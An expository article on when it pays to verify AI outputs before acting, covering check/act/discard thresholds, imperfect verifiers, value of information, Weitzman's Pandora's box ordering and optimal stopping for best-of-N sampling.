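# When it is worth paying to verify an AI output before acting on it

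## The choice between acting, checking and discarding

Verifying an AI output, such as an answer, a software patch, a proof or a report, means finding out whether it is right before acting on it. The output is usually quick and cheap to produce. A language model, an AI system that writes text or code in response to a prompt, can write ten patches for a bug in a few minutes, but a developer may then need an hour to read one of them properly. Whoever receives the output can check it, use it unchecked, or discard it. Long before language models existed, engineers studied this choice for parts arriving at a factory, and physicians studied it for patients who might have a disease. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI outputs.

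The choice for a single output depends on four quantities. B is the gain from acting on a right output, L is the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c is the cost of a check, all in the same unit, whether money or hours. The fourth, p, is the probability that the output is right, judged before any check.

### The rule for a perfect check

An output is right with probability p. Acting on it gains B if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, so acting without checking is worth pB − (1−p)L on average. Discarding it is worth 0. A perfect check costs c and always reveals whether the output is right. Someone who checks first acts only if the output is right, so checking is worth pB − c on average.

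Checking is better than discarding when c < pB. It is better than acting unchecked when pB − c > pB − (1−p)L, which simplifies to c < (1−p)L. Checking is therefore the best choice when p is between c/B and 1 − c/L. If p is lower, the output is too unlikely to be right to be worth checking, and if p is higher, the check costs more than the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose acting on a correct output gains B = 100, acting on a wrong one loses L = 400, and checking costs c = 20. Checking is then the best choice when the probability p that the output is correct is between 0.20 and 0.95. At p = 0.90, checking has an expected value of 70, against 50 for acting unchecked. At p = 0.97, acting is better, at 85 against 77 for checking. If L is zero, checking is never better than acting, however doubtful the output. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of readers who accept, verify or discard AI-generated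 text, behaves the same way, as its simulated reader accepts everything when the stakes are zero in every domain.

The zero for discarding is a convention, and often a poor one, because many people have something to fall back on. In the model that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, set out, a worker who detects an error in the AI's output redoes the task by hand, at the usual cost and with the usual chance of failure. If the fallback is worth V, discarding yields V and a perfect check yields pB + (1−p)V − c. With V = 30 in the example, the lower limit for checking rises from 0.20 to about 0.29, while the upper one hardly moves. A good fallback therefore mostly removes checks on weak outputs. (The economics of search turns this around and asks how good the fallback must be before one more check only just repays its cost; that level is the reservation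 value.)

### Checks that make mistakes

Few checks are perfect. A test suite can pass a broken patch, and a tired reader can reject a sound proof. Two rates describe how accurate a check is: the true-accept rate t, the share of right outputs that it passes, and the false-accept rate f, the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Someone who acts on every passed output and discards the rest can expect a net gain of ptB − (1−p)fL − c. With p = 0.90, t = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the example gives 85.5 − 8 − 20 = 57.5. This is 7.5 more than acting unchecked, whereas a perfect check would gain 20 more.

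| p | Act unchecked | Perfect check | Imperfect check (t = 0.95, f = 0.20) | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −350 | −10 | −82.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −150 | 30 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 70 | 57.5 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 85 | 77 | 69.75 | 0 |

The check's errors matter most in the middle of the table. At p = 0.50, a perfect check is well worth doing, but the imperfect one is worse than discarding the output. The errors narrow the range of p in which checking is worthwhile from 0.20–0.95 to roughly 0.57–0.92.

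A check's precision is the share of passed outputs that are right. It equals pt / (pt + (1−p)f), where p is the probability that an output is right before checking, t is the share of right outputs that pass, and f is the share of wrong outputs that pass. The same check has a precision of 98% when p is 0.90 but only 54% when p is 0.20. Acting on an output is worthwhile only if its probability of being right exceeds L/(B+L), where B is the benefit of acting on a right output and L is the loss from acting on a wrong one. That threshold is 0.80 here, so when p is 0.20, acting isn't worthwhile even if the output passes.

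Measured rates can be much worse than those in the example. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 19 models wrote to check solutions to 222 tasks, using 4,993 hidden solutions, some right and some wrong. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the right solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the wrong ones. The programs of the highest-scoring model, GPT-6-astra, accepted 67.4% of the right solutions and rejected 94.6% of the wrong ones. With t = 0.674 and f = 0.054 in the example at p = 0.90, the check is worth 58.5 before its cost, so it is worth running only if it costs less than 8.5. Nearly all of the lost value comes from right outputs that the check rejects.

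In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, however, 88% to 96% of the false rejections behind those averages came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. A developer can detect such a program by running it once on a solution known to be right.

Rejecting outputs creates work when a person has to look into each rejection. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that flag fabricated or garbled references in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the bad references and 15.4% of the valid ones. At those rates, if ten references in a thousand are bad, an editor has to look up about nine bad references and 152 valid ones. This is why Kim and colleagues treat the rate of false alarms, more than the share of errors caught, as the limit on whether a venue can use such a tool.

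### Value of information

A check has value only if it can change a decision. In the example, at p = 0.90, a person without a check would act on the output. A perfect check would leave that decision unchanged nine times in ten and prevent a loss of 400 one time in ten, so it is worth 40 before its cost. When p is below 0.80, the person would otherwise discard the output, so the check's whole value comes from identifying right outputs that they can then use. A perfect check is therefore worth the smaller of pB and (1−p)L. At these stakes, that value peaks at 80 when p = 0.80, so a check that costs more than 80 is never worth buying.

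Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Before subtracting the cost of obtaining the information, its value is never negative for a person deciding alone, because they can ignore what they observe. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) credits this result to Blackwell (1953) and Howard (1966). The value can be negative when several parties interact. For instance, traders can end up worse off if someone announces the outcome before they trade.

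The value of a check can also be exactly zero. The imperfect check above cannot change the decision when p is below about 0.46, because even a pass leaves the probability under 0.80, or when p is above about 0.98, because even a failure leaves it over 0.80. In either case, the check is not worth running, even if it is free. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a similar case in medicine, where a patient's symptoms make tuberculosis so likely that a negative result on Xpert, a molecular test, would still leave the probability above the level at which a doctor should treat. The test is pointless because the doctor would treat the patient whatever the result.

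The score for a check has to compare the best decision before the check with the best decision after it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a score based on how far the check lowers the expected loss of the action under consideration is never positive, so an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) using that score would never check anything. In the example, a person who acts whatever the result gets 100 nine times in ten and −400 once, which averages 50, the same as before the check.

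Wang and colleagues apply the corrected score to agents that act on stored facts. Their example is a delivery address, saved sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. An agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. Only L differs between the two cases. With the earlier values of 0.90 for p, 100 for B and 20 for the cost of the imperfect check, acting unchecked is best until L reaches about 306. Checking is best from there to about 3,275. Above that, discarding the output without checking is best, because an output that passes the check still has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, and the gain no longer covers both that risk and the cost of the check. A more accurate check might still make the output worth using.

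In tests on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools, the resulting adaptive procedure spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs. Neither let a harmful action through its gate, but both were cautious. The adaptive procedure let 44.2% of actions proceed, and the fixed policy let 38.8% proceed.

### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is easy once p, B and L are known, but they are hard to estimate. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for p. Wang and colleagues note that it is informative but too high, and they use it as one of several inputs to an estimate fitted on past cases.

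B and L are no easier to estimate, judging by medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer introduced the three-way rule as a choice between treating, testing and withholding treatment. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis above which treatment without a further test is worthwhile. Calculations from mortality and side effects gave 2% to 3%, while physicians, when asked, gave 20% to 50%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that treating a sick patient gains 39 times what treating a healthy one loses; a threshold of 50% implies that the two are equal. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to harm they inflict than to harm they fail to prevent, and that the calculations may omit real pressures such as scarce resources. They found only five studies and do not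 settle which range is closer to the truth. The size of the gap is still a reason to be careful about a seemingly precise L for an AI output, where the record is much shorter.

### A whole batch at once

Factories make the same comparison when a delivery of parts arrives. Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his *Out of the Crisis*, gives an all-or-none rule. Suppose inspecting one part costs k1, and taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that fails because of a bad part costs k2. The factory should then inspect every part if the defective fraction is above k1/k2 and none if it is below. With k1 as c, k2 as L and the defective fraction as 1−p, the condition for inspecting is c < (1−p)L. The other condition is unnecessary because the supplier replaces bad parts and the factory has no reason to discard the delivery.

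SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells Deming's example of a television maker that tested every integrated circuit for $0.30, when a bad circuit cost $30 to put right. Testing would have broken even if 1 circuit in 100 were bad. Only 15 in 100,000 were, so full inspection wasted almost the whole $0.30 on each circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. The same account describes a department store where checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would break even at 1 mistake in 2,000 transactions. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, which made it cheaper to check every transaction.

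The rule is to inspect all parts or none because every part has the same chance of being bad, so the same inequality applies to each. Deming says the rule holds only if the supplier's process is stable. He warns against skipping inspection out of ignorance, and he recommends rules by Joyce Orsini for deliveries whose quality varies unpredictably around the break-even point. For example, where k2 is between 10 and 1,000 times k1, the buyer tests 200 parts and inspects the rest only if at least one of the 200 is bad. A company that knows only that its model is right 97% of the time on some kind of task is at best in the stable case, and a new model or a new kind of request can change the error rate without warning. To check only some outputs, the company needs a signal that shows which ones are more likely to be wrong.

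### One task or many

So far we have considered outputs one at a time. In practice there are many, and it matters a great deal whether they answer the same task or different ones. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues allow for both in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), where a system may follow a rejection by drawing another response to the same prompt or moving on to a different prompt.

Suppose ten outputs each have p = 0.30, with B, L and c as before and a perfect check. If they belong to ten separate tasks, each check is worth 30 − 20 = 10, and the ten together are worth 100. The decisions are also independent of one another, at least until checkers run out of hours and have to choose which outputs to check. If the ten outputs are candidates for one task, a person checks them in turn and stops at the first right one, because a second right answer adds nothing, so the ten together are worth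 about 32.

The figure of 32 depends on the candidates succeeding or failing independently. A p of 0.30 can also mean that the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. In that case, if the first candidate fails, the remaining nine will fail too.

Systems usually get several candidates by sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt and draws one at random, so repeating the prompt can give a different response. A scorer, often a second model called a reward model, gives each response a number, where higher is better. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-N sampling as drawing N responses, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score. A larger N raises both the expected score and the cost of generation.

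The response with the highest score can still be wrong. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates coverage, the chance that the samples include a right answer, from the chance that the scorer picks it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the scorer's chance of picking a right answer using two distributions of scores, one for right responses and one for wrong ones. The system returns a right response when the best score among the right ones beats the best among the wrong ones, so when the number of samples, N, is large, the result depends on the top end of each distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger N can even do harm if the scorer has flaws, because more samples mean more chances of getting a response that scores well because of those flaws.

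The imperfect check from before can also select among responses, by scoring each pass 1 and each failure 0 and breaking ties at random. With ten independent samples and p = 0.30, at least one is right 97% of the time, but the selected response is right only about 67% of the time, and more samples barely improve that. Acting on the selected response without a further check loses 66 on average. Checking it perfectly first turns that loss into an average gain of about 47, after subtracting the check's cost of 20.

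## Weitzman's search problem: which output to check first

The ten candidates in the last section were interchangeable, so the order of checking didn't matter. But candidates for one task often differ, for instance when they come from different models, or when one method is cautious and another ambitious. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order for inspecting such options. He called this puzzle Pandora's problem.

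### The rule

A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each box holds a reward v, and she knows how likely each possible reward is but not which one is inside. Opening a box costs c and reveals v. The rewards are independent, so she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and stops when she likes. She then keeps the best reward she has found, or a fallback she had from the start. She cannot take a box she has not opened. She wants to maximize her expected reward minus the total cost of opening boxes. With AI outputs, each candidate is a box, the reward is what the candidate is worth to whoever acts on it, and c is the cost of producing and checking it, mostly checking.

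A plan for this search could be very complicated, because the next box to open might depend on everything found so far. If each of n boxes has s possible rewards, there are sⁿ possible histories, as Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, point out. Weitzman's solution needs only one number per box, the reservation value z, which solves

E[max(v − z, 0)] = c.

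The left side is the average amount by which the box improves on a reward of z in hand. Someone who holds exactly z therefore breaks even by opening the box, and opening it is worthwhile only if she holds less. The best plan is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the z of every closed box. Each z depends only on its own box, so adding a box requires only one new calculation.

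For an output that is worth B if right and nothing if wrong, the equation gives z = B − c/p. With B = 100, c = 20 and p = 0.30, z is about 33, so a person should check the output if her fallback is worth less than 33. This is the last section's lower limit for checking, rearranged. There is no upper limit or loss L here because the searcher has to check before acting and a perfect check catches every wrong output.

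If all the candidates have the same B, the candidate with the highest p/c, the chance of success per unit of checking cost, has the highest z. Weitzman notes that searching in order of p/c is also the known way to look for a lost object. Suppose one patch is right with probability 0.5 and costs 20 to review, while another is right with probability 0.3 and can be tested conclusively for 6. With B = 100, their reservation values are 60 and 80. Testing the less likely patch first is worth 45 on average, while reviewing the more likely one first is worth 42.

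### Two approaches to one task

The best order for checking outputs is less obvious when the rewards differ too. Suppose a team has two AI approaches to one task and will use only one result. The steady approach gives a result worth either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The bold approach gives a result worth 240 one time in five and 0 otherwise.

| | Steady | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worth | 100 or 55 | 240 or 0 |
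| Chance of the higher worth | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average worth | 77.5 | 48 |
| Cost of the check | 15 | 20 |
| Average net value if it is the only candidate | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

The reservation value z is 70 for the steady result, from 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15, and 140 for the bold one, from 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20. The team should therefore check the bold result first, even though the steady one has a higher average, a better worst case and a cheaper check.

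If the team checks the bold result first, it finds 240 one time in five and stops. Otherwise it checks the steady result, which is worth 62.5 on average after subtracting the cost of the check. This plan is worth −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78. If the team checks the steady result first, it will always check the bold one too, because even the steady result's highest value, 100, is below the bold result's reservation value of 140. This plan is worth 110 − 35 = 75. Both plans end with the same result, but checking the bold one first has a one-in-five chance of saving the 15 that the steady check costs, which accounts for the difference of 3.

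The payoffs and costs come from Weitzman's example, in which a research department can develop two production processes, alpha and omega. The figures of 70, 140 and 78 come from Beyhaghi and Cai's 2023 survey, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, which leaves out the delays in Weitzman's version. In that version, alpha takes one period to develop, omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Developing omega first is still better, but its expected value is only 56.3, compared with 55.9 for developing alpha first. The reservation values, which now allow for interest, are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. A long delay in checking a bold output therefore removes most of the advantage of checking it first.

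### Why no other plan does better

Weitzman's proof works by induction on the number of closed boxes. He assumes the rule is best with m boxes closed and adds one more. He then shows that if a plan starts with any box other than the one with the highest z, moving the highest-z box to the front gives a better plan.

*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a shorter argument that also yields the value of the best plan. The argument is framed in terms of financial options and goes roughly as follows.

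1. Imagine an investor who pays the cost of every check. In return, if the searcher takes a box whose reward is above its z, the investor receives the excess over z. The searcher keeps the smaller of v and z, which we can call the capped reward.
2. The excess over z averages exactly c, by the definition of z. The investor therefore breaks even at best, and loses money if the searcher ever opens a box, finds more than z and leaves it.
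3. The value of any plan is the searcher's capped reward plus the investor's profit. Since that profit is never positive on average, no plan can be worth more than the average of the highest capped reward among all the boxes.
4. Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. When the searcher finds a reward above a box's own z, it is also above the z of every box still closed, so she stops and takes it, and the investor breaks even. The box she takes also has the highest capped reward, because the closed boxes all have lower caps.

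In the example, the capped reward is 55 or 70 for the steady result and 0 or 140 for the bold one. The larger of the two averages 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, as before. The second step relies on the boxes being independent. If an earlier box gave information about a later one, the searcher could open the later box only when its prospects were good, and the excess would no longer average c.

The reservation value is a special case of the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in the tutorial *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as the certain payoff that would make a person indifferent between taking it and continuing with a project. John Gittins's theorem covers a wide class of problems in which someone repeatedly chooses which of several independent projects to advance by one step, and it shows that the best policy is always to choose the project with the highest index. The theorem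 came before Weitzman's result, but according to Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, Weitzman reached his independently and people noticed the connection only afterwards. The general theorem is useful for AI outputs because it allows a check to have several stages, such as compiling a patch, running its tests and then reading it, with a new index after each stage.

### Upside and the order of checking

Opening a box now rather than later makes sense because it might end the search. A poor reward doesn't end the search, so how poor it is doesn't affect the order. If the steady result were worth 100 or 0 instead of 100 or 55, its reservation value would still be 70 and the bold result would still go first, though the plan would be worth only 56. Spreading a box's rewards further apart around the same average can raise its reservation value and never lowers it. Weitzman concludes that long shots with large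 payoffs are prime candidates for early investigation, even if they are unlikely to be the final choice.

The last section valued a check by how much it improves the next decision. That is correct for a single output, but it can give the wrong order for several. With nothing in hand, checking the steady result gains 62.5 and checking the bold one gains 28. A team that went by immediate gain would start with the steady result and average 3 less than if it had started with the bold one. Scully and Terenin give a similar case. A searcher holds 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The first box has the larger immediate gain, 1 against 0.6, but the second has the higher reservation value, 13 against 12. Starting with the second is worth 11.4, and starting with the first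 is worth 11.3. The loss is small in this case, but they cite examples where it is arbitrarily large.

The immediate gain is the right measure if the search ends after one check, so a reviewer who has time for only one of the two results should check the steady one. Weitzman notes that if the searcher may open only m of the n boxes, his rule does not determine which m to choose, although it gives the right order once she has chosen them. This seriously limits the rule's use for a team that is short of reviewers.

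The rule also assumes that checks run one after another. Running both checks at once is worth 75, the same as the worse order, because the team always pays for both. Teams may still prefer this when they need results quickly. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) studies an intermediate case, where the searcher opens boxes in batches of limited size and pays a setup cost.

### How well AI outputs fit

Weitzman's searcher knows the distribution of rewards in each box. A team using AI has at best a record of past tasks, and the reservation value depends on rare successes, which such a record covers worst. If the bold approach works one time in ten instead of one in five, its reservation value drops from 140 to 40 and the team should check the steady result first. The order changes at a success rate of about 12%, and a team would need many past attempts to tell 12% from 20%.

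*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) notes that the distribution for a language model is implicit in its weights and that people can learn about it only by sampling. In *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026) estimate the reservation values directly from earlier requests. Their boxes are competing language models that a company can query for the same request. The usual practice is to try cheap models first and move to expensive ones if the answer looks unreliable, but Weitzman's order can start with an expensive model if its best answers are good enough. Samples from a single model given the same prompt all have the same reservation value if nothing distinguishes them, so the rule only determines when to stop.

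Weitzman's rule also assumes that opening a box reveals exactly what is inside, but few checks of AI outputs reveal exactly what an output is worth. In Belloni and colleagues' setting, the company learns an answer's worth only after deploying it, and never learns the worth of the answers it passed over. The rule still works if v stands for the expected worth of an output given the result of its check, but a noisy check reduces the upside. This affects long shots most, because most of them are wrong and the check accepts some of the wrong ones. Suppose the team uses the imperfect check from the last section, which passes 20% of wrong outputs, on the bold result, and acting on a wrong one gains and loses nothing. A bold result that passes then has a 54% chance of being worth 240, or about 130 on average, and the reservation value falls from 140 to 73. If the check passed more than about 22%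 of wrong outputs, the team would check the steady result first.

Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, tested this kind of reasoning on the choice of which AI model should answer a question. A rough estimate of how well each model will do is always available, and a more accurate one takes extra computation. For mathematics problems, the more accurate estimate uses the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reasoning, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.154 to 0.096. Their method chose models about as well as a system that always obtained the more accurate estimates, and it obtained far fewer of them. It can also choose a model without obtaining that model's more accurate estimate, which Weitzman's rule forbids.

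The assumption that earlier finds stay available suits AI outputs better than it suits job offers or houses. A patch that a developer has checked and set aside remains available, though it may stop working once colleagues change the surrounding code. The assumption matters mainly when outputs vary in quality, because if each output is simply right or wrong, the search ends at the first right one. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) lists work on variants in which rewards decay after a box is opened or the searcher must accept or reject each reward immediately. For immediate decisions, Beyhaghi and Cai report that a simple threshold policy secures at least half of the best achievable value, even if the searcher cannot choose the order.

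### When one failure lowers the odds of the rest

Independence is harder to defend. Candidates for one task share its difficulty, and samples from one model share whatever the model failed to learn. (Experiments on repeated sampling, described later, measure how far their errors coincide.)

Suppose the p of 0.30 for the ten candidates in the last section is an average over two kinds of task. On half of the tasks the model is right 60% of the time, and on the other half it is never right. After one failed check, the chance that the task is solvable falls from 50% to 29%, and the next candidate's p falls to 0.17. Its reservation value is now about −17, so a person with a fallback of zero should stop. Checking one candidate and then stopping is worth 10 on average. Someone who treats the candidates as independent still puts the reservation value at 33, keeps checking until one passes or all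 ten have failed, and loses about 67 on average.

In this case, she can easily fix the problem by recomputing p after every failure and stopping when B − c/p falls below her fallback. Further failures only lower p, so a check that isn't worthwhile now won't become worthwhile later. Correlation can also have the opposite effect. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives language-model agents a task in which exactly one box contains a prize, so each empty box makes the others more promising. Competing diagnoses of a single bug behave the same way if one of them must be right.

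Choosing what to check first is difficult when the candidates differ and are related in different ways. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs small tests before training a large language model. If one combination of architecture and training method does badly, other combinations that share either component probably will too, so each check also gives information about the unchecked candidates. Weitzman thought it plausible that a box closely correlated with others should be opened earlier, other things being equal, but he saw no simple rule for this. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) describes the conflict between finding a good box quickly and learning about the rest, and confirms that the rule for independent boxes can fail to give the best plan.

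The best plan may even be impossible to learn from data. In *Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) describe a case where the contents of the first few boxes encode the location of the one good box. A searcher who knew the code would go straight to that box, but no one could learn an arbitrary code from a reasonable number of past examples. They therefore compare their methods with a less demanding standard, the best plan that fixes the order in advance and decides only when to stop.

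Most results measured against this standard concern a version in which boxes contain prices and the searcher wants the lowest total of price and opening costs. Chawla and colleagues found a method whose total is at most 9.22 times that of the best fixed order. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, then showed that Weitzman's rule does better if the searcher recomputes the reservation values after each box. The factor is 4.428 if she considers only that the search has not yet ended, and 5.828 if she uses the exact price she found. Bansal and colleagues reduced the factor to 4. No efficient method can improve on this unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to verify is also quick to solve.

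These guarantees are of limited help to someone checking AI outputs, because she wants the largest gain after costs. Suppose a right output is worth 100, and the total cost includes both checking and any part of the 100 she fails to obtain. A plan with a total cost of 40 leaves a net gain of 60. A plan that costs twice as much leaves 20, and one that costs three times as much loses 20, although both are within a factor of 4 of the first plan's cost. Chawla and colleagues prove that, again unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best net gain, even when compared only with plans that fix in advance which boxes to open. Their proof uses instances built to be hard, so it doesn't show how well recomputed reservation values would do on ordinary AI samples.

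Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, consider a searcher who has no idea how the rewards are related and wants to limit her worst possible regret. In her worst case, at most one box contains a prize, and it is the one she is least likely to open. Adding boxes makes her less willing to start if they cost at least as much to open as the cheapest one she already has. As the number of boxes grows, the chance that she opens any falls towards zero if all cost nearly the same. Someone who maximizes expected value would not react this way, since she can ignore extra boxes. Auster and Che suggest giving the searcher recommendations so that she has a place to begin. A scorer's rough ranking could do the same for a person facing twenty similar AI answers.

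## Best-of-N sampling with a stopping rule: when to stop generating

Repeated samples from one model all have the same reservation value, so the system only has to decide when to stop. Ordinary best-of-N sampling generates all N outputs even if the first one is excellent. With a stopping rule, the system decides after each output whether to generate another.

### The rule for identical samples

Suppose a team can generate as many outputs as it likes and pays c to generate each one and check its value v, which always follows the same known distribution. The team should stop at the first output worth at least the reservation value z, defined as before by E[max(v − z, 0)] = c. This threshold stays the same even after ten poor outputs in a row, because the eleventh comes from the same distribution.

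The whole search is also worth exactly z. If an output reaches z with probability q, the search takes 1/q outputs on average and costs c/q. The output that ends the search exceeds z by c/q on average, so subtracting the cost of the search leaves z.

If outputs are either right or wrong, the cost of a check affects only whether to start. With B = 100, c = 20 and p = 0.30, an unlimited supply of independent candidates is worth 33, slightly more than the 32 for a supply of ten. If outputs vary in quality, the cost also determines how good an output has to be before you stop.

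### How cheap generation changes the search

In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier work out the case where v is uniform between 0 and 1. An output beats z with probability 1 − z, and then by (1 − z)/2 on average, so the average improvement is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

z = 1 − √(2c),

and the expected number of outputs is 1/(1 − z). The example is more general than it looks. If the team measures an output by its rank, meaning the share of the model's outputs for that prompt that it beats, then the ranks are uniform for any continuous distribution of rewards.

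The cost c has two parts, generation and checking. The table shows what happens when each becomes cheaper.

| Cost of generating | Cost of checking | Threshold z | Average number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 |

In the first row, checking accounts for eight ninths of the cost, so making generation free only extends the search from 2.4 outputs to 2.5, which slightly increases the reviewer's work. The number of outputs grows with 1/√c, so c must fall to a quarter before the search becomes twice as long. In the third row, generation is the larger cost, and making it free extends the search from 5.8 outputs to 10. The length of the search depends mainly on the more expensive step, which is usually the check when a person has to read the patch or proof.

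The best amount of sampling also depends on the shape of the distribution, so it can differ greatly between two models with the same average quality. Suppose the average worth is still 0.5, but v has an exponential distribution, in which very good outputs are rare but their worth has no upper limit. At c = 0.09, the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.86, and the average number of outputs generated rises from 2.4 to 5.6.

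A fixed N does worse than the stopping rule in the uniform example. At c = 0.09, the best fixed N is 2, which yields 0.49 after costs, compared with 0.58 for the rule. At c = 0.005, the best fixed N is 13, which yields 0.86, compared with 0.90. The rule matches the average quality of best-of-N with an average of (N + 1)/2 outputs. For N = 40, that is 20.5 outputs, a saving of 48.75%, and the saving is below half for every N.

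### Learning the threshold while sampling

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) adapts the rule to a new prompt, for which the distribution is unknown. The algorithm uses the scores so far to compute an upper confidence bound on z, which is very likely to be at least the true z, and stops when the best score reaches this bound. A high estimate is safer than a low one because overestimating z leads to some extra outputs, which also improve the estimate, while underestimating it ends sampling before the system can collect data to correct the error.

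Scores also have no common scale. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 can be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. Subtracting a fixed cost from such scores makes little sense. Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert each score into an acceptance rate, a rough estimate of the chance that a user would accept the output. They take as a benchmark κ the score at the 99th percentile of the model's outputs for that prompt. An output with score v then has the acceptance rate

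min(2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ), 1).

An output at or above the benchmark has a rate of 1. The rate falls to 0.54 one point below the benchmark and to 0.24 two points below. A cost of 0.001 is now a thousandth of the value of an accepted output.

Once it has a minimum number of outputs, the algorithm does the following after each new one.

1. It takes the scores above the median, raises e to the power of each, and fits an exponential distribution to the results. It ignores the lower half because only good outputs can end the search.
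2. It computes a high and a low estimate of how far this upper tail extends. The two move closer together as outputs accumulate.
3. It uses the low estimate to place the benchmark and the high estimate to predict how good further outputs might be. Both choices raise the estimate of z.
4. It solves for z and stops if the best acceptance rate so far is at least that high.

The experiments used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 100 from HH-RLHF, two public datasets for research on instruction following and human preferences. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered the prompts, and two reward models scored the answers. This made 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model, each with 960 responses. Kalayci and colleagues replayed each set of responses in 100 random orders.

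For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the algorithm matched the quality of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer outputs, and it saved the most at the highest targets. With the same budget, its best output beat best-of-N's in more than 54% of comparisons in most cost settings (50% would mean no difference). It also matched or beat the most profitable fixed N in nearly all cases without knowing that N in advance.

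The algorithm's advantage at equal budgets is small, but the test was demanding because, in the comparisons of quality and budget, best-of-N had a separate N for each prompt, matched to the samples the algorithm used or the quality it achieved on that prompt. The gains therefore come from stopping early after a lucky draw and continuing after unlucky ones. A company that uses one N for every prompt could gain more, because the algorithm would also move samples from prompts that need few to prompts that need many. The saving of 15% to 35% is also a fair portion of the nearly 50% possible in the uniform example, although the two measure quality differently.

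The tail fit exponentiates the raw scores, so it depends on the units in which a reward model reports them, a weakness that these experiments could not reveal. Jacobson and colleagues found that answers to one prompt typically spread over 0.63 to 0.97 points under the two reward models in the original tests, but over less than 0.01 points under a third, ArmoRM. With ArmoRM, the error in estimating the best output's rank was more than one and a half times as large with raw scores as with rescaled ones. Dividing all scores by their typical spread before the fit removes the problem.

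### What the guarantee covers

Kalayci and colleagues also bound how much score, net of sampling cost, a system loses by having to learn z instead of knowing it from the start. The proof assumes that outputs are independent and that their scores follow a distribution from a family specified in advance. The proof counts only the loss in runs where the confidence bound holds, which should be at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs for a chosen δ. For exponential distributions whose mean is at least 2.7 times the cost of an output, the loss is at most about the mean, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors that could be large.

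The proof has a gap even in this case, because the published formula caps the margin it adds to the observed mean at 50%. After one output, the true mean is below 1.5 times the observed mean only about 51% of the time, far short of 95% confidence. The proof supports the margin only once the formula gives a value below 50%, which takes about 370 outputs at 95% confidence. The theorem also doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which fits a tail to exponentiated scores and estimates the benchmark as it goes, so only the experiments support that version.

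### BEACON's Bayesian rule

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread are unknown. The system starts with an uninformative prior over both and makes a Bayesian update after each output. It needs three outputs before the estimates are usable, and in the main tests it could generate at most 32.

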